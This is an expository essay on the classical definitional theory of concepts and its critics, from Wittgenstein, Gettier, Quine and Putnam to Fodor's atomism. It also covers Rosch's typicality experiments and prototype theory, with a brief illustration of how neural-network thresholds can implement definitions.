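# Concepts as sets of properties: the classical view and the connectionist challenge

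## What does it mean to say that a concept is a set of properties?

A concept is a mental representation that people use to sort things, draw inferences and build thoughts. Anyone who thinks that birds fly uses a concept of birds and a concept of flying. Psychologists and philosophers write these in capitals, BIRD and FLY, to distinguish the concepts from the words and the animals. On the classical view, the oldest theory of what concepts consist of, a concept is a definition, meaning a set of properties that everything under the concept must have and that nothing else has in full. The view goes back to Plato and Aristotle. *Concepts and Cognitive Science* (Laurence and Margolis, 1999) dates the first serious challenges to the 1950s in philosophy and the 1970s in psychology. Psychologists then turned to theories of graded similarity, on which a thing belongs to a category because it resembles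 a stored summary or stored examples. From the 1980s on, artificial neural networks, computer models made of many simple connected units, complicated the question further because they learn to classify things without being given a definition. Researchers dispute whether what these networks learn is a set of properties.

Cognitive scientists generally agree, as Rips, Smith and Medin (2012) note, that concepts are mental representations. Some philosophers instead use the word for an abstract object, the meaning that a word expresses, which belongs to no particular mind. The logician Gottlob Frege held that two people can grasp the same meaning but can never have the same idea, since an idea belongs to one person only. Laurence and Margolis answer that two people can share a concept by each having an instance of one type, just as they can utter the same sentence although each makes a separate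 noise. Christopher Peacocke, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), worries instead that there may be concepts no human being will ever acquire, perhaps because the species will die out first, and it would be odd for a mental representation to exist in nobody's mind. The usual reply is that such concepts are types without instances. A theorist can accept both mental representations and the abstract meanings they express, but the psychological usage is more useful for asking what people store and use.

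The *extension* of a concept is the set of things that fall under it, so the extension of BIRD is the set of all birds. A concept is more than its extension. TRIANGULAR and TRILATERAL apply to exactly the same figures, but they are different concepts because one is about angles and the other is about sides. A *property* is a characteristic that a thing may have, such as having feathers, and a *feature* is the representation of a property in a mind or a network. "A concept is a set of properties" is therefore shorthand for saying that a concept is a set of features. If the theory is right, BIRD contains a representation of having feathers.

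### Necessary and sufficient conditions

BACHELOR is the stock example. It consists of the features UNMARRIED, MALE and ADULT; whatever has all three properties is a bachelor, and whatever lacks one is not. Geometry gives a cleaner case. Smith and Medin (1981), in *The Classical View*, break SQUARE into four features: closed figure, four sides, sides of equal length, equal angles. In general, for a concept C with defining properties P1 to Pn:

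*x is a C if and only if x has P1 and x has P2 and … and x has Pn.*

The "only if" half makes each property *necessary*, meaning that every C has it. The "if" half makes the properties *jointly sufficient*, meaning that anything with all of them is a C. A definition can meet one condition and fail the other. If we remove equal angles from the definition of SQUARE, it includes every rhombus, and if we add "red", it excludes blue squares. Dennis Earl, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts*, calls the first kind of definition too broad and the second too narrow. Earl traces the search for counterexamples to Socrates, who in Plato's dialogues asks what piety is and does not accept a list of pious acts as an answer.

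Because a classical definition joins its properties with "and", membership is all or none, and no member can be a better member than another, as Lupyan points out in *Categorization* (2026). No property can make up for the lack of another. A concept also cannot consist of alternatives. A strike in baseball may be called or swinging, so STRIKE has no classical definition unless both kinds share a set of properties that is sufficient for being a strike.

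A property can be true of every instance of a concept without being necessary in the intended sense. Smith and Medin give the hypothetical example that no bachelor wears a wedding band. Not wearing one would then be true of every bachelor, just as being unmarried is. But a bachelor who put on a ring would still be a bachelor, whereas one who got married would not. They also assume that the definition of a narrower category includes the definition of the wider category it belongs to, so the features of QUADRILATERAL (closed, four-sided) recur in SQUARE, and those of BIRD in ROBIN.

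The features in a definition are themselves concepts, so definitions must eventually end in primitives, which have no definition. Empiricist philosophers wanted these primitives to be sensory. John Locke, for example, described the idea of the sun as an aggregate of bright, hot, roundish and in constant regular motion. Later defenders of the classical view mostly dropped this requirement. In an analysis of CHAIR that Laurence and Margolis reproduce, the linguist and philosopher Jerrold Katz lists ARTIFACT and FURNITURE as well as the legs, the back and the seat. Smith and Medin see no reason why a function, such as holding liquid, should not be a defining feature of CUP. They attribute the impression that functions cannot define concepts to laboratory habit. Clark Hull, who began the experimental study of the view in 1920, used novel visual forms because they let him control exactly which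 features all the instances shared, and two generations of experimenters followed him.

### What one set of features was supposed to explain

Much of the classical view's appeal is that the same few features could explain many things, including how people categorise objects and how they learn concepts. On the classical account, as Margolis and Laurence set it out in *Concepts* (2003), a person decides whether something is a bird by breaking BIRD into its features and checking each one against the object. If any feature doesn't apply, the object is not a bird. Learning reverses this process, as the learner starts with the features and assembles them in the light of experience. Eve Clark proposed such a sequence for the word "brother". The child begins with MALE and NOT ADULT, which would fit any boy, and in later stages drops the age restriction and adds SIBLING and RECIPROCAL.

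The same features explain why we can make some inferences without checking the facts. "Smith is a bachelor, so Smith is a man" is secure in a way that "Smith is a weightlifter, so Smith is a man" is not. Philosophers call a statement *analytic* when its meaning alone makes it true. The classical explanation is containment, which comes from Immanuel Kant. The concept MAN is part of the concept BACHELOR, so the conclusion only restates part of the premise. Katz drew eight such conclusions from there being a chair in the room, including that the room contains an artifact and a seat for one person.

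The definition also determines reference, the relation between a concept and the things it is about. The concept's extension is everything that meets the conditions, regardless of what anyone judges. The view therefore allows for mistakes, as any theory of concepts must. For example, a person who takes a bat for a bird has applied BIRD to something that fails its conditions.

The same account covers complex concepts. BLACK CAT has BLACK and CAT as parts, and its extension is whatever falls under both. This is a simple case of *compositionality*, the principle that the parts of a complex thought and the way they combine determine its content. Compositionality also explains why someone can understand "smallest sub-atomic particle" on first hearing, an example from the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (1998). On the classical view, BACHELOR is much the same kind of combination,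 but it has its own word.

This economy also makes the view vulnerable, because if one set of features both guides how people sort things and fixes what the concept refers to, evidence that people sort by something else threatens the whole view. In *Concepts*, Shea (2024) recalls the early hope that a definition would answer both the psychologist's question (what information do people use?) and the philosopher's (what does the concept refer to, and why?), but concludes that researchers have to keep the two questions sharply apart.

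### An analysis, or a summary in memory

Philosophers and psychologists have defended different theories under the same name. The philosophical version concerns *analyses*, which are statements of what it takes to be a C that hold in every possible world, that is, however things might have been. It is not enough for two properties to always occur together in the actual world. As far as anyone knows, every creature with a heart has kidneys and vice versa, but a creature with only one of the two is conceivable, so having kidneys is not part of an analysis of having a heart. Such an analysis need not describe anyone's mental processes. Earl observes in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy that for those who take concepts to be abstract objects, it would not matter if the ideas in people's heads had no defining conditions.

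The psychological form, which Smith and Medin set out, is the hypothesis that a person stores in memory one summary of a whole class, such as birds, with no separate entries for robins, chickens or a pet canary. The summary often comes from abstracting over instances, and it need not correspond to any possible instance. The person retrieves and examines the same summary in every test, so the summary of FRUIT is the same whether the question is about apples or olives. Experiments can provide evidence about this hypothesis, though the early ones provided less than they seemed to. In work from 1956 that Lupyan describes, Jerome Bruner and colleagues invented categories such as "all red triangles" and measured how quickly people found the rule. The results show that people can learn definitions, but not that CHAIR or BIRD has one, because the experimenters had built the definitions into the categories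 they invented.

What would refute the classical view depends on whether it is taken in its philosophical or its psychological form. The philosopher Georges Rey pointed out that looking like a bird is different from being one, so people could sort birds by their look even if the correct analysis of BIRD mentions something else. *An improved reply to the argument from categorization* builds on Rey's distinction to argue that evidence about how people categorise does not refute the classical view. That seems right for the philosophical form. It helps the psychological form less, because a stored definition that plays no part in sorting must have some other function before anyone has reason to believe it exists. Smith and Medin do give it one. They distinguish the *core* of a concept, which holds the definition and shows how the concept relates to others, from an *identification procedure*,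 which uses mostly perceptual signs to recognise instances.

### Decomposition, definition and stability

The psychological form contains three separable claims. The *decomposition claim* is that concepts have representations of properties as their parts. Laurence and Margolis distinguish two readings of "parts". On the containment reading, the part occurs whenever the whole does, so a person cannot think BACHELOR without thinking UNMARRIED, just as nobody can utter the sentence "Tony dropped the accordion" without uttering "accordion". On the inferential reading, someone can think RED without thinking COLOUR, provided they are ready to infer that a red thing is coloured.

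The *definition claim* is that the properties are individually necessary and jointly sufficient for falling under the concept, so a thing either falls under it fully or not at all. The *stability claim* is that a concept consists of the same properties every time it is used.

Prototype theorists, as Margolis and Laurence describe them, think a concept is made up of features but has no definition. The features stand for properties that the concept's instances *tend* to have, and a thing needs only enough of them to fall under the concept. A penguin can therefore count as a bird without flying. So showing that a concept has no definition would not show that it has no parts, which would take a separate argument. But if a concept has no parts, no set of its parts can define it.

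Stability can fail even for concepts whose definitions are beyond dispute. A square can be defined as a closed plane figure with four equal sides and equal angles, or as one with four equal sides whose neighbouring sides meet at right angles. Both definitions are correct, and a person could switch between them without ever misclassifying a square. Ordinary concepts vary more than this. In an example of Shea's, someone thinking of hunting birds draws on different information about birds than someone thinking of keeping them as pets. Shea does not infer that they have different concepts. Shea reserves "concept" for the lasting representation and calls the information that goes with it a "conception", which keeps the concept stable by excluding the properties from it. The philosopher Edouard Machery applies "concept" to at least some of the information itself, namely the bodies of knowledge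 that people retrieve by default from long-term memory when they reason and categorise. This is a weaker version of the stability claim, since the default information can stay constant while the full set of properties in use changes.

### Another meaning of "classical"

In debates on neural networks, "classical" usually describes a theory of how the mind works, not the view that concepts have definitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* uses "classical theory of the mind" for the theory that the mind is something like a digital computer processing a symbolic language. This theory leaves open whether the symbols have definitions. Jerry Fodor, a leading defender of a language of thought, accepted the theory but rejected definitions. In his later work, a concept such as BIRD is a symbol without semantic structure, which gets its content from its relation to the world.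 "Symbol processing" is therefore a safer name for the theory than "classical". Conversely, even a very small network can implement a definition without symbol processing.

A neural network consists of *units*, each with a numerical activity, and connections between them, each with a positive or negative *weight*. To find a unit's activity, one multiplies the activity of every unit that feeds into it by the weight of the connection and adds up the results. In many networks the unit stays at zero unless this sum reaches a threshold. Units usually stand in *layers*, with input units that receive information, output units that give the result, and hidden units in between. Suppose four input units each detect one property of a figure, taking the value 1 if it is closed, has four sides, has equal sides or has equal angles, respectively, and 0 otherwise. If each connects to a single output unit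 with a weight of 1 and the threshold is 4, the output unit is active only for squares, which matches the classical definition. If the threshold is 3, the output unit is also active for rhombuses and oblongs, so the network uses the same features but no longer applies the definition. Networks that learn seldom have a separate unit for each feature or concept, so researchers look at many units together. The *activation vector* of a group of units lists their activities at one moment, and these serve as coordinates. Two units give a point on a plane and three give a point in three-dimensional space. The same arithmetic holds for a thousand units, though nobody can picture that space. The *distance* between two vectors is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries. The vector (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) lies about 0.14 from (0.8, 0.2, 0.4) and about 1.13 from (0.1, 0.9,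 0.4), so by this measure it is much more like the first. Subtracting vector a from vector b gives the *direction* from point a to point b, and two pairs of points can lie far apart and still have the same direction between their members.

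## Do ordinary concepts have definitions?

The classical view requires most everyday concepts to have definitions, not only SQUARE and BACHELOR. Ludwig Wittgenstein denied that the things we call games share a defining set of properties. Other critics pointed to the long record of failed definitions. W. V. O. Quine doubted that any statement is true by meaning alone, and Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that people can think about gold without knowing what makes something gold. Psychologists looked for evidence of definitions in how people understand sentences.

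### Games and family resemblance

Wittgenstein's argument appeared in the *Philosophical Investigations* of 1953. It runs roughly as follows:

1. If GAME has a definition, all games share a set of properties that nothing else has in full.
2. Games share no such set.
3. People use the concept GAME perfectly well all the same.
4. So GAME has no definition, and a concept can do its work without one.

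Wittgenstein supports the second premise with a survey of games, which Shawver reprints with a commentary in *Aphorism 65-69 from Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations*. Some games have winners and losers, but a child throwing a ball at a wall and catching it neither wins nor loses. Patience has no competing players. Chess and tennis take different kinds of skill, and ring-a-ring-a-roses is amusing but has little else in common with either. Wittgenstein compared games to relatives, who may share a build, an eye colour or a way of walking without all sharing any one of them. He called this *family resemblance*. He also compared a concept to a thread, which holds together although no single fibre runs its whole length.

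Every game has at least one of the overlapping sets of properties, but this does not help the classical view, because a classical definition cannot consist of alternatives. Wittgenstein dismissed calling this something that games have in common as playing with words.

The best-known reply to Wittgenstein is a definition. In *The Grasshopper*, first published in 1978, Suits (2005) defines playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer wants the ball in the hole but accepts rules that forbid the easiest way of getting it there, because those rules make golf possible. The definition covers more of Wittgenstein's cases than one might expect. It fits patience, for example, because the rules stop the player from simply sorting the cards by hand. Ring-a-ring-a-roses is harder to fit, because it is not obvious what the children are trying to achieve that the rules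 make more difficult. A defence of Suits in the New Statesman (2019) counts a mountaineer who would refuse a helicopter ride as an example, but concedes that the definition does not exactly fit the English word "game". *On the Concept of a Game* (2011) argues that Suits's conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient.

If Suits were right, Wittgenstein would lose his main example, and *The Definition of 'Game'* (2009) points out that his general case against definitions would be much less persuasive. But the third premise would still hold. People used the word "game" competently long before 1978, so if they had Suits's definition, they had it without being able to state it.

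Wittgenstein also held that GAME has no fixed boundary, because nobody has drawn one. We can draw one for a special purpose, just as we can stipulate that a pace is 75 centimetres, but people measured in paces before anyone did that. Concepts without fixed boundaries have unclear cases, which are awkward for a theory on which membership is all or none. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two replies. The first is that there may be a sharp line between bald people and everyone else, but we don't know where it is. The second is that perhaps a definition can be as vague as the concept it defines, as when BLACK CAT inherits its unclear cases from BLACK and CAT. The second reply seems more plausible to me as a description of ordinary concepts, but it gives up the sharp boundary to keep the list of conditions.

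### The record of failed definitions

Philosophers have tried hardest with the concepts that matter most to them, and KNOWLEDGE once looked like a success. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, sets out the usual definition. A person S knows that P if and only if

- P is true,
- S believes that P, and
- S is justified in believing that P.

Gettier's counterexamples depend on the assumptions that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that anyone who is justified in believing one thing and correctly deduces another from it is justified in believing the second too.

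Suppose Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job and, without knowing it, also has ten coins in his pocket. His belief is therefore true, and it is justified because he deduced it from something he had strong evidence for. Yet he doesn't know it, because he based his belief on the coins in Jones's pocket, and it is true because of the coins in his own.

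In Gettier's other case, Smith has good evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He picks a city at random and deduces that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones turns out to be driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona, so Smith again has a justified true belief without knowledge. Both cases show that the three conditions are not jointly sufficient. Each may still be necessary, and many philosophers responded by adding a fourth condition, though Laurence and Margolis report that no version has become uncontroversial.

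Everyday concepts are no easier to define. Jerry Fodor tried to define the verb "paint", and even allowed himself to use the noun "paint" in the definition. "Cover with paint" fails because an exploding paint factory may cover the spectators without painting them. Requiring an agent doesn't help, since someone who kicks over a bucket of paint and covers their shoes has not painted them. Requiring that the agent intend to cover the surface still wrongly includes Michelangelo, who intentionally covered the Sistine ceiling with paint but was painting a picture on it, not painting the ceiling. If covering the surface must be the agent's main intention, Michelangelo counts as painting his brush when he dips it in paint. Laurence and Margolis suspect that this last description is odd but not false. But even BACHELOR has disputed cases, such as the Pope.

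This record supports an inductive argument against definitions. If most concepts had definitions, more than two thousand years of searching should have turned up many, but it has turned up few, so most concepts probably have none. The most promising reply, which Margolis and Laurence attribute to Georges Rey and Christopher Peacocke, is that definitions are *tacit*, meaning that people use them without being able to state them. The counterexamples give this reply some support. Readers who cannot define knowledge still see at once that Smith lacks it, so they must be relying on something they cannot put into words. But they might be relying on remembered examples of knowledge and lucky guesses rather than on a definition, so the tacit reply needs independent evidence.

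### Quine on truth by meaning

Quine's objection concerns the analytic statements that definitions produce:

1. If a concept has a definition, some statements about it are true by meaning alone, such as "bachelors are unmarried".
2. No discovery could give us reason to reject such a statement.
3. A suitable discovery could give us reason to reject any statement.
4. So no statement is true by meaning alone, and no concept has a definition.

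The third premise comes from Quine, who held, following the physicist Pierre Duhem, that we never test a statement on its own. Opponents of Copernicus argued that if the earth moved, the stars would appear to shift over the year, and nobody could see such a shift. This assumed that the stars were fairly close, so Copernicans could still say the earth moved if they supposed the stars were further away. Since we can always choose which assumption to give up, no statement is immune to revision.

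Putnam added cases in which scientists gave up what had looked like a definition. The Encyclopedia of the Mind's *Classical Theory of Concepts* describes one involving momentum, which Newtonian physics defined as mass times velocity. Physicists later found that momentum is conserved, and treated this as an empirical law. When special relativity conflicted with the definition, they revised the definition. Putnam also imagined discovering that cats are robots controlled from Mars, in which case not even "cats are animals" would be true by definition.

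The best reply rejects the second premise. Laurence and Margolis argue that a statement can be true by meaning even if we have to investigate what it means and can get it wrong. They also doubt that the examples generalise. If a man sincerely says that he killed his father but that his father is neither dead nor dying, we would naturally conclude that he is using the words in an unusual sense, whatever else we discover. Putnam himself exempted what he called "one-criterion" concepts, such as VIXEN (a female fox), which do not belong to a cluster of scientific laws as momentum does. Quine's argument is therefore strong against definitions that would settle scientific questions in advance, but much weaker against definitions in general.

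### Thinking about gold without knowing what gold is

Kripke and Putnam aimed their arguments at theories of names and of words for natural kinds, such as gold and tigers. Applied to concepts, the reasoning is this:

1. On the classical view, a person's concept refers to whatever fits the definition that the person has in mind.
2. People have concepts of gold, tigers and smallpox although their beliefs about these things are often false, or too few to single them out.
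3. Their concepts refer to gold, tigers and smallpox nonetheless.
4. So a definition in the mind is not what determines the reference of these concepts.

People once thought evil spirits caused smallpox. We say they were wrong about smallpox, which makes sense only if they were thinking about the same disease we are. If their beliefs had defined the concept, they would have been thinking about some other possible disease. People may also have a concept without knowing enough to define it. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but arguably had a separate concept of each.

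The properties that people do associate with a kind also fail as definitions. A tiger may have three legs and no stripes, and an animal that looks exactly like a tiger may have the wrong inner nature to be one. Putnam's most famous example is Twin Earth, a planet where the liquid that fills the lakes and seas looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before modern chemistry, people on Earth and Twin Earth would have described their "water" in the same way. Yet on Putnam's view, people on Earth were thinking about H2O and people on Twin Earth about XYZ.

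Appealing to definitions that only experts know would solve only part of the problem. It would deal with elms, since a botanist can tell them from beeches, but not with smallpox at a time when nobody knew its cause, or with Twin Earth before chemistry. It also conflicts with the psychological form of the classical view, which holds that the definition is in the ordinary person's mind. The philosophical form fares better, since having atomic number 79 may well be both necessary and sufficient for being gold. But chemists discovered this by experiment, not by analysing the concept, so some defenders restrict the classical view to concepts such as those of logic and mathematics. Replacing definitions with typical properties would not solve the problem, as Margolis and Laurence note, because people can be just as wrong about what is typical.

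### Testing for hidden parts

If people have tacit definitions, these might affect how they understand words. "Convince", on the usual analysis, means "cause to believe", so CONVINCE should contain BELIEVE and take more effort to process. Walter Kintsch tested this in work from 1974 that Laurence and Margolis describe. Participants listened to a sentence for its meaning and responded as soon as they heard a particular speech sound. An earlier study had found slower responses when the sound followed a rare word, presumably because rare words take more effort. Kintsch kept word frequency constant and found that responses were equally fast after supposedly complex words like "convince" and simpler ones like "believe".

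Fodor, Garrett and colleagues (1980) used a different method in *Against definitions*. They asked people to judge how closely two words in a sentence are related, a method Pitt (1999) sets out in detail in *In defense of definitions*. In "John hit Mary", "John" is the subject of the verb and "Mary" is its object. "John killed Mary" appears to have the same structure. But if "kill" means "cause to die", the sentence has a hidden second clause in which "Mary" is the subject of "die", so "Mary" is no longer in a direct grammatical relation to "John". People should then rate the two names as less closely related in "John killed Mary" than in "John hit Mary".

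Failing to find this difference would mean little if the ratings could not reveal hidden structure, so Fodor and colleagues first tried the method on pairs such as "John wanted an apple" and "John ate an apple". Eating relates John to an actual apple, whereas wanting need not, and this difference doesn't depend on defining either verb. The ratings differed for these pairs but not between verbs like "kill" and verbs like "hit". Fodor and colleagues concluded that the definitions have no psychological reality.

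Pitt objects that the check showed only that the ratings respond to differences that do not come from definitions. The ratings might still miss differences that do. Gergely and Bever (1986), in *Related intuitions and the mental representation of causative verbs*, used three techniques and found that ratings of relatedness do not follow the structural distance between words. The ratings did vary with how people pictured the event, including how directly one participant acted on the other. If so, comparing "kill" with "hit" does not test for hidden structure.

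Kintsch's result also has other possible explanations. People may process a familiar definition as a single unit, or BELIEVE may be part of CONVINCE only in the inferential sense, which would not make CONVINCE slower to process. These experiments therefore do not refute tacit definitions, but the tacit reply still lacks the independent evidence it needs.

### Partial definitions and full ones

*Neoclassical* theories keep necessary conditions but do not require them to be jointly sufficient. Nothing counts as killing unless something dies, even if nobody can complete the definition of KILL. Colours are an especially clear case, since whatever is blue is coloured, but we cannot get blue by adding to being coloured some further property that is independent of being blue. Pitt concludes that a concept may have parts without having a definition. Gergely and Bever similarly suggest that verbs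 such as "kill" have a structure that marks them as verbs of causing, together with a context-dependent stereotype that guides their use.

Evidence from children may support such partial structure. Stringer (2012) varied components of verb meaning in an experiment and found that children as young as two years and ten months already used the matching syntax accurately. Stringer infers that children acquire word concepts piece by piece, and therefore that the concepts have parts. The inference isn't conclusive, since a child might learn several facts about a concept one after another without any of them becoming part of it.

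A neoclassical theory keeps the claim that concepts decompose into parts but gives up the claim that they have definitions. Necessary conditions alone do not determine what a concept refers to. Being coloured, for example, is necessary for being red, but blue things are coloured too. A neoclassical theory therefore has to explain what else determines a concept's extension.

Some concepts, including SISTER, VIXEN and many in mathematics, do seem to have full definitions. Pitt points out that English speakers hear "male father" as repetitive, which is easy to explain if FATHER contains MALE. Legal concepts often have definitions too, because legislators write them. They may define a minor as anyone under eighteen, for example. Wittgenstein's remark about drawing a boundary for a special purpose fits the legal and mathematical cases well. A concept has a definition where people have laid down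 conditions for it, but this gives little reason to expect one for GAME or TIGER.

### Concepts without parts

Fodor drew a more radical conclusion from the failure of definitions. He proposed that most *lexical* concepts (those expressed by a single word) have no parts, a theory called *conceptual atomism*. On this view, BROWN DOG consists of BROWN and DOG, but DOG is not made up of simpler concepts such as ANIMAL or FURRY. In a 1998 book, discussed in Stainton and Viger's *Review of Concepts* (2000), Fodor held that a person could in principle have any one of these lexical concepts without having any other. He thus rejected the decomposition claim as well as the definition claim.

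On this theory, DOG is a concept of dogs because the mental symbol is causally connected to dogs. In the simplest version, a symbol refers to whatever reliably causes it. But a fox running past on a dark night may also cause someone to think DOG, even though the concept does not refer to foxes. Fodor answers that foxes trigger the symbol only because dogs do, whereas dogs would trigger it even if foxes never did. An atomist can therefore allow for ignorance and error, since the symbol may stay connected to dogs even when a person is wrong about almost everything to do with them.

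Atomists must still explain why "John killed Mary" implies that Mary died. They attribute this to a separate rule of inference rather than to DIE being part of KILL. Pitt objects that if FATHER and MALE are both atoms, it is a brute fact that fathers are male, and the rule linking them is of the same kind as one linking "has two parents" to "has fewer than six parents". Causal connections alone may also fail to distinguish concepts with the same extension, such as BUYING and SELLING, since whenever someone buys something, someone sells it.

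The most notorious objection to atomism is that it makes too many concepts innate. Fodor thought that to learn a concept is to assemble it from concepts one already has. A concept without parts cannot be assembled, so nobody can learn it, and CARBURETOR and QUARK must be innate. Most critics take this to show that one of the premises is false, but Fodor accepted the conclusion, a position that Rey (2018), in *Remembering Jerry Fodor and his work*, calls "mad dog nativism". Still, anyone who agrees that learning is assembly, and that most concepts have no definition, has to say what those concepts are assembled from. Prototype theorists have an answer, because on their view concepts have parts but no definitions.

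Margolis and Laurence reject the premise about learning instead. A child who meets cats may store how they look and sound, and come to think that anything with the same hidden nature is a cat. This information connects the child's symbol CAT to cats, so the child has acquired the concept through experience. But none of the information is part of CAT, because other information could have set up the same connection. The account works best for natural kinds, which do not include artifacts such as carburettors, but it shows that a concept without parts need not be innate.

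Atomism also seems to leave concepts with no explanatory role, since a bare symbol cannot explain how people sort things or which examples they find typical. Atomists attribute both to information people associate with the concept. Margolis and Laurence find it odd that such central facts would be unrelated to a concept's nature. They propose a compromise in which an atomic core determines reference and a prototype attached to it explains much of how people use the concept. On this proposal, BIRD would still refer to birds even if a person revised every belief about them, as long as the causal connection to birds survived.

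## What do judgements of typicality reveal?

The idea of prototypes entered psychology through experiments on *typicality*, or how good an example of a category people judge something to be. Most people judge a robin to be a better example of a bird than a penguin. The classical view gives no reason to expect this, because a penguin meets any correct definition of BIRD as fully as a robin does.

### Better and worse examples

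In the early 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch asked people to rate how well various things fitted their "idea or image" of a category, from 1 for a very good example to 7 for a very poor one or a non-member. The instructions for a later version of the task used the examples of a true red and a purplish red, and a retriever and a Pekinese, to explain that the ratings were not about which one people preferred. Chairs were rated the best examples of furniture and oranges the best examples of fruit, while telephones and olives were far down the lists. Hampton (1997), in *Psychological representations of concepts*, reports that the average ratings were highly reliable, but notes the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou's caution that averages over a large group stay much the same from one group to the next even if individuals disagree. The ratings may therefore describe a population better than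 they describe any one person's concept.

Typicality also affects how quickly people judge category membership. In a verification task, people judge as quickly as they can whether a statement such as "a robin is a bird" is true, and Rosch found that they confirm such statements faster for typical members. Edward Smith, Edward Shoben and Lance Rips found that people confirm that a chicken is an animal faster than they confirm that it is a bird. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people store categories in a hierarchy, with CHICKEN under BIRD and BIRD under ANIMAL. If people worked out that a chicken is an animal from its being a bird, confirming that it is an animal should take longer. A plausible explanation for the result is that chickens are poor examples of birds.

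People also rely on typicality when they generalise. In an experiment described in *Inductive judgments about natural categories*, participants learned that one species of mammal, such as horses, had an unknown disease, and estimated what proportion of other species' members had it. Their estimates depended partly on how typical the species were.

### What good examples have in common

Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, proposed that a thing seems typical of a category to the extent that it shares properties with the other members. They chose 120 names of everyday things, 20 from each of six categories, and asked 400 students to write down properties of the things named. Each name went to 20 students, who had a minute and a half to respond to it. Two judges then deleted properties that were plainly false of an item and added any from the category's list that were plainly true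 of it.

Rosch and Mervis scored each item by giving each of its properties a weight equal to the number of items in the category that had it, then adding up the weights. An item with three properties, found in 15, 8 and 1 of the items, would score 24. They then ranked the items by this score and by other people's ratings of typicality. A correlation of 1 between the two rankings would mean that they were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated.

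| Category | Correlation with typicality | Properties common to the five most typical items | Properties common to the five least typical items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 0.88 | 13 | 2 |
| Vehicles | 0.92 | 36 | 2 |
| Fruit | 0.85 | 16 | 0 |
| Weapons | 0.94 | 9 | 0 |
| Vegetables | 0.84 | 3 | 0 |
| Clothing | 0.91 | 21 | 0 |

Hardly any property belonged to all 20 items in a category. Four of the categories had one such property and two had none. Even these properties were mostly useless for a definition, because many things outside the category had them too. You can eat any fruit, for example, but you can also eat bread. Yet when Rosch and Mervis told people about the results, their listeners generally insisted that the members must have a lot in common. The last two columns of the table suggest why. People who hear "vehicle" probably think of cars and trucks, which do have a lot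 in common, and forget about lifts and skates.

Rosch and Mervis could only measure correlations in natural categories, so they also invented categories of letter strings and controlled which letters the strings had in common. Strings that shared more letters with the rest of their category were easier to learn, and people identified them faster and rated them as better examples. This is better evidence that shared properties produce typicality, at least in categories people have just learned.

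The lists of properties are weaker evidence that the categories have no definitions. In *The Classical View*, Smith and Medin suggest that people may list the properties they use to recognise things, while the definition contains something more abstract. Clothing might be whatever is intended for humans to wear, and someone with ninety seconds to describe a shirt could easily leave that out. Hampton had looked for definitions more directly in 1979, by interviewing people about which properties were important in defining categories such as FRUIT and FISH and which would matter in borderline cases. For most of the categories, no set of required properties separated the things that other participants accepted as members from the things they rejected. The properties were either too general, such as being alive, or true of many members but not all, such as flying. This test could still miss definitions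 that people cannot state.

The breadth of the category matters as well. When Rosch and Mervis repeated the listing task with pictures of objects from narrower categories, such as cars, chairs and lamps, they found many more properties that all members shared. The case against common properties is therefore strongest for broad categories such as FURNITURE.

### Are bookends furniture?

A penguin can be an atypical bird and still be fully a bird, so differences in typicality do not show that membership comes in degrees. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) tested membership separately from typicality. Thirty Princeton students decided, in each of two sessions, whether each of 540 items belonged to a given category, and another 24 students rated the items for typicality. The first group agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, and they gave the same answers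 both times. They disagreed with one another about items of intermediate typicality, such as bookends, and often changed their own answers between sessions. McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories have no clear boundaries.

Smith and Medin offer two ways to reconcile such results with definitions. Some people may have an incomplete concept that lacks a few of the defining features. Others may have two definitions for one word. A tomato is a fruit on a technical definition, because it has seeds, but a vegetable on an everyday definition based on its role in meals, and someone who knows both could give either answer. But it is hard to think of two definitions of furniture that would explain why answers about bookends vary. Incomplete concepts would have to be very common to explain the results. Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*,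 reanalysed 482 of the items and found that for 324 of them the share of "yes" answers lay between 5% and 95%. The items were not a random sample of the things people classify, so this doesn't mean that two-thirds of everyday objects are borderline. Still, the participants were students classifying furniture, fruit and clothing, and one would expect them to have mastered those concepts if anyone has.

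### A weighted sum and a threshold

Prototype theory explains both typicality and uncertain membership by similarity. A *prototype* is a stored summary of the properties typical of a category, weighted by importance. It need not match any actual member. In the simplest version of the theory, a person compares a thing x with the prototype of a concept C by adding up the weights of the properties that match:

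*S(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₙfₙ(x)*

Here fᵢ(x) is 1 if x has property i and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the weight of that property. The person judges x to be a C if S(x) is at least a threshold t. Suppose the prototype of BIRD has the six properties below, with invented weights, and the threshold is 9.

| Property | Weight | Robin | Penguin | Bat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has feathers | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
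| Has wings | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Has a beak | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Flies | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Lays eggs | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Sings | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **16** | **16** | **12** | **6** |

The robin and the penguin count as birds, but the bat does not. The robin is more typical than the penguin because it scores higher. No single property is necessary, since a plucked robin lacks only feathers, the heaviest property, and still scores 12, which is enough to count as a bird. No single property is sufficient either, since none has a weight of 9. If we raise the threshold to 16, however, each property becomes necessary and all six together are sufficient. A classical definition is therefore the special case in which the threshold equals the total weight, as it did when the output unit described earlier had a threshold of 4 and picked out only squares.

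We also need to explain where the weights come from. Rosch and Mervis relate family resemblance to *cue validity*, which is how often a property occurs in the category divided by how often it occurs in all the relevant categories. If 20 out of 50 egg-laying animals in a sample were birds, laying eggs would have a cue validity of 0.4 for BIRD. Feathers would have a cue validity close to 1, because hardly anything but birds has them.

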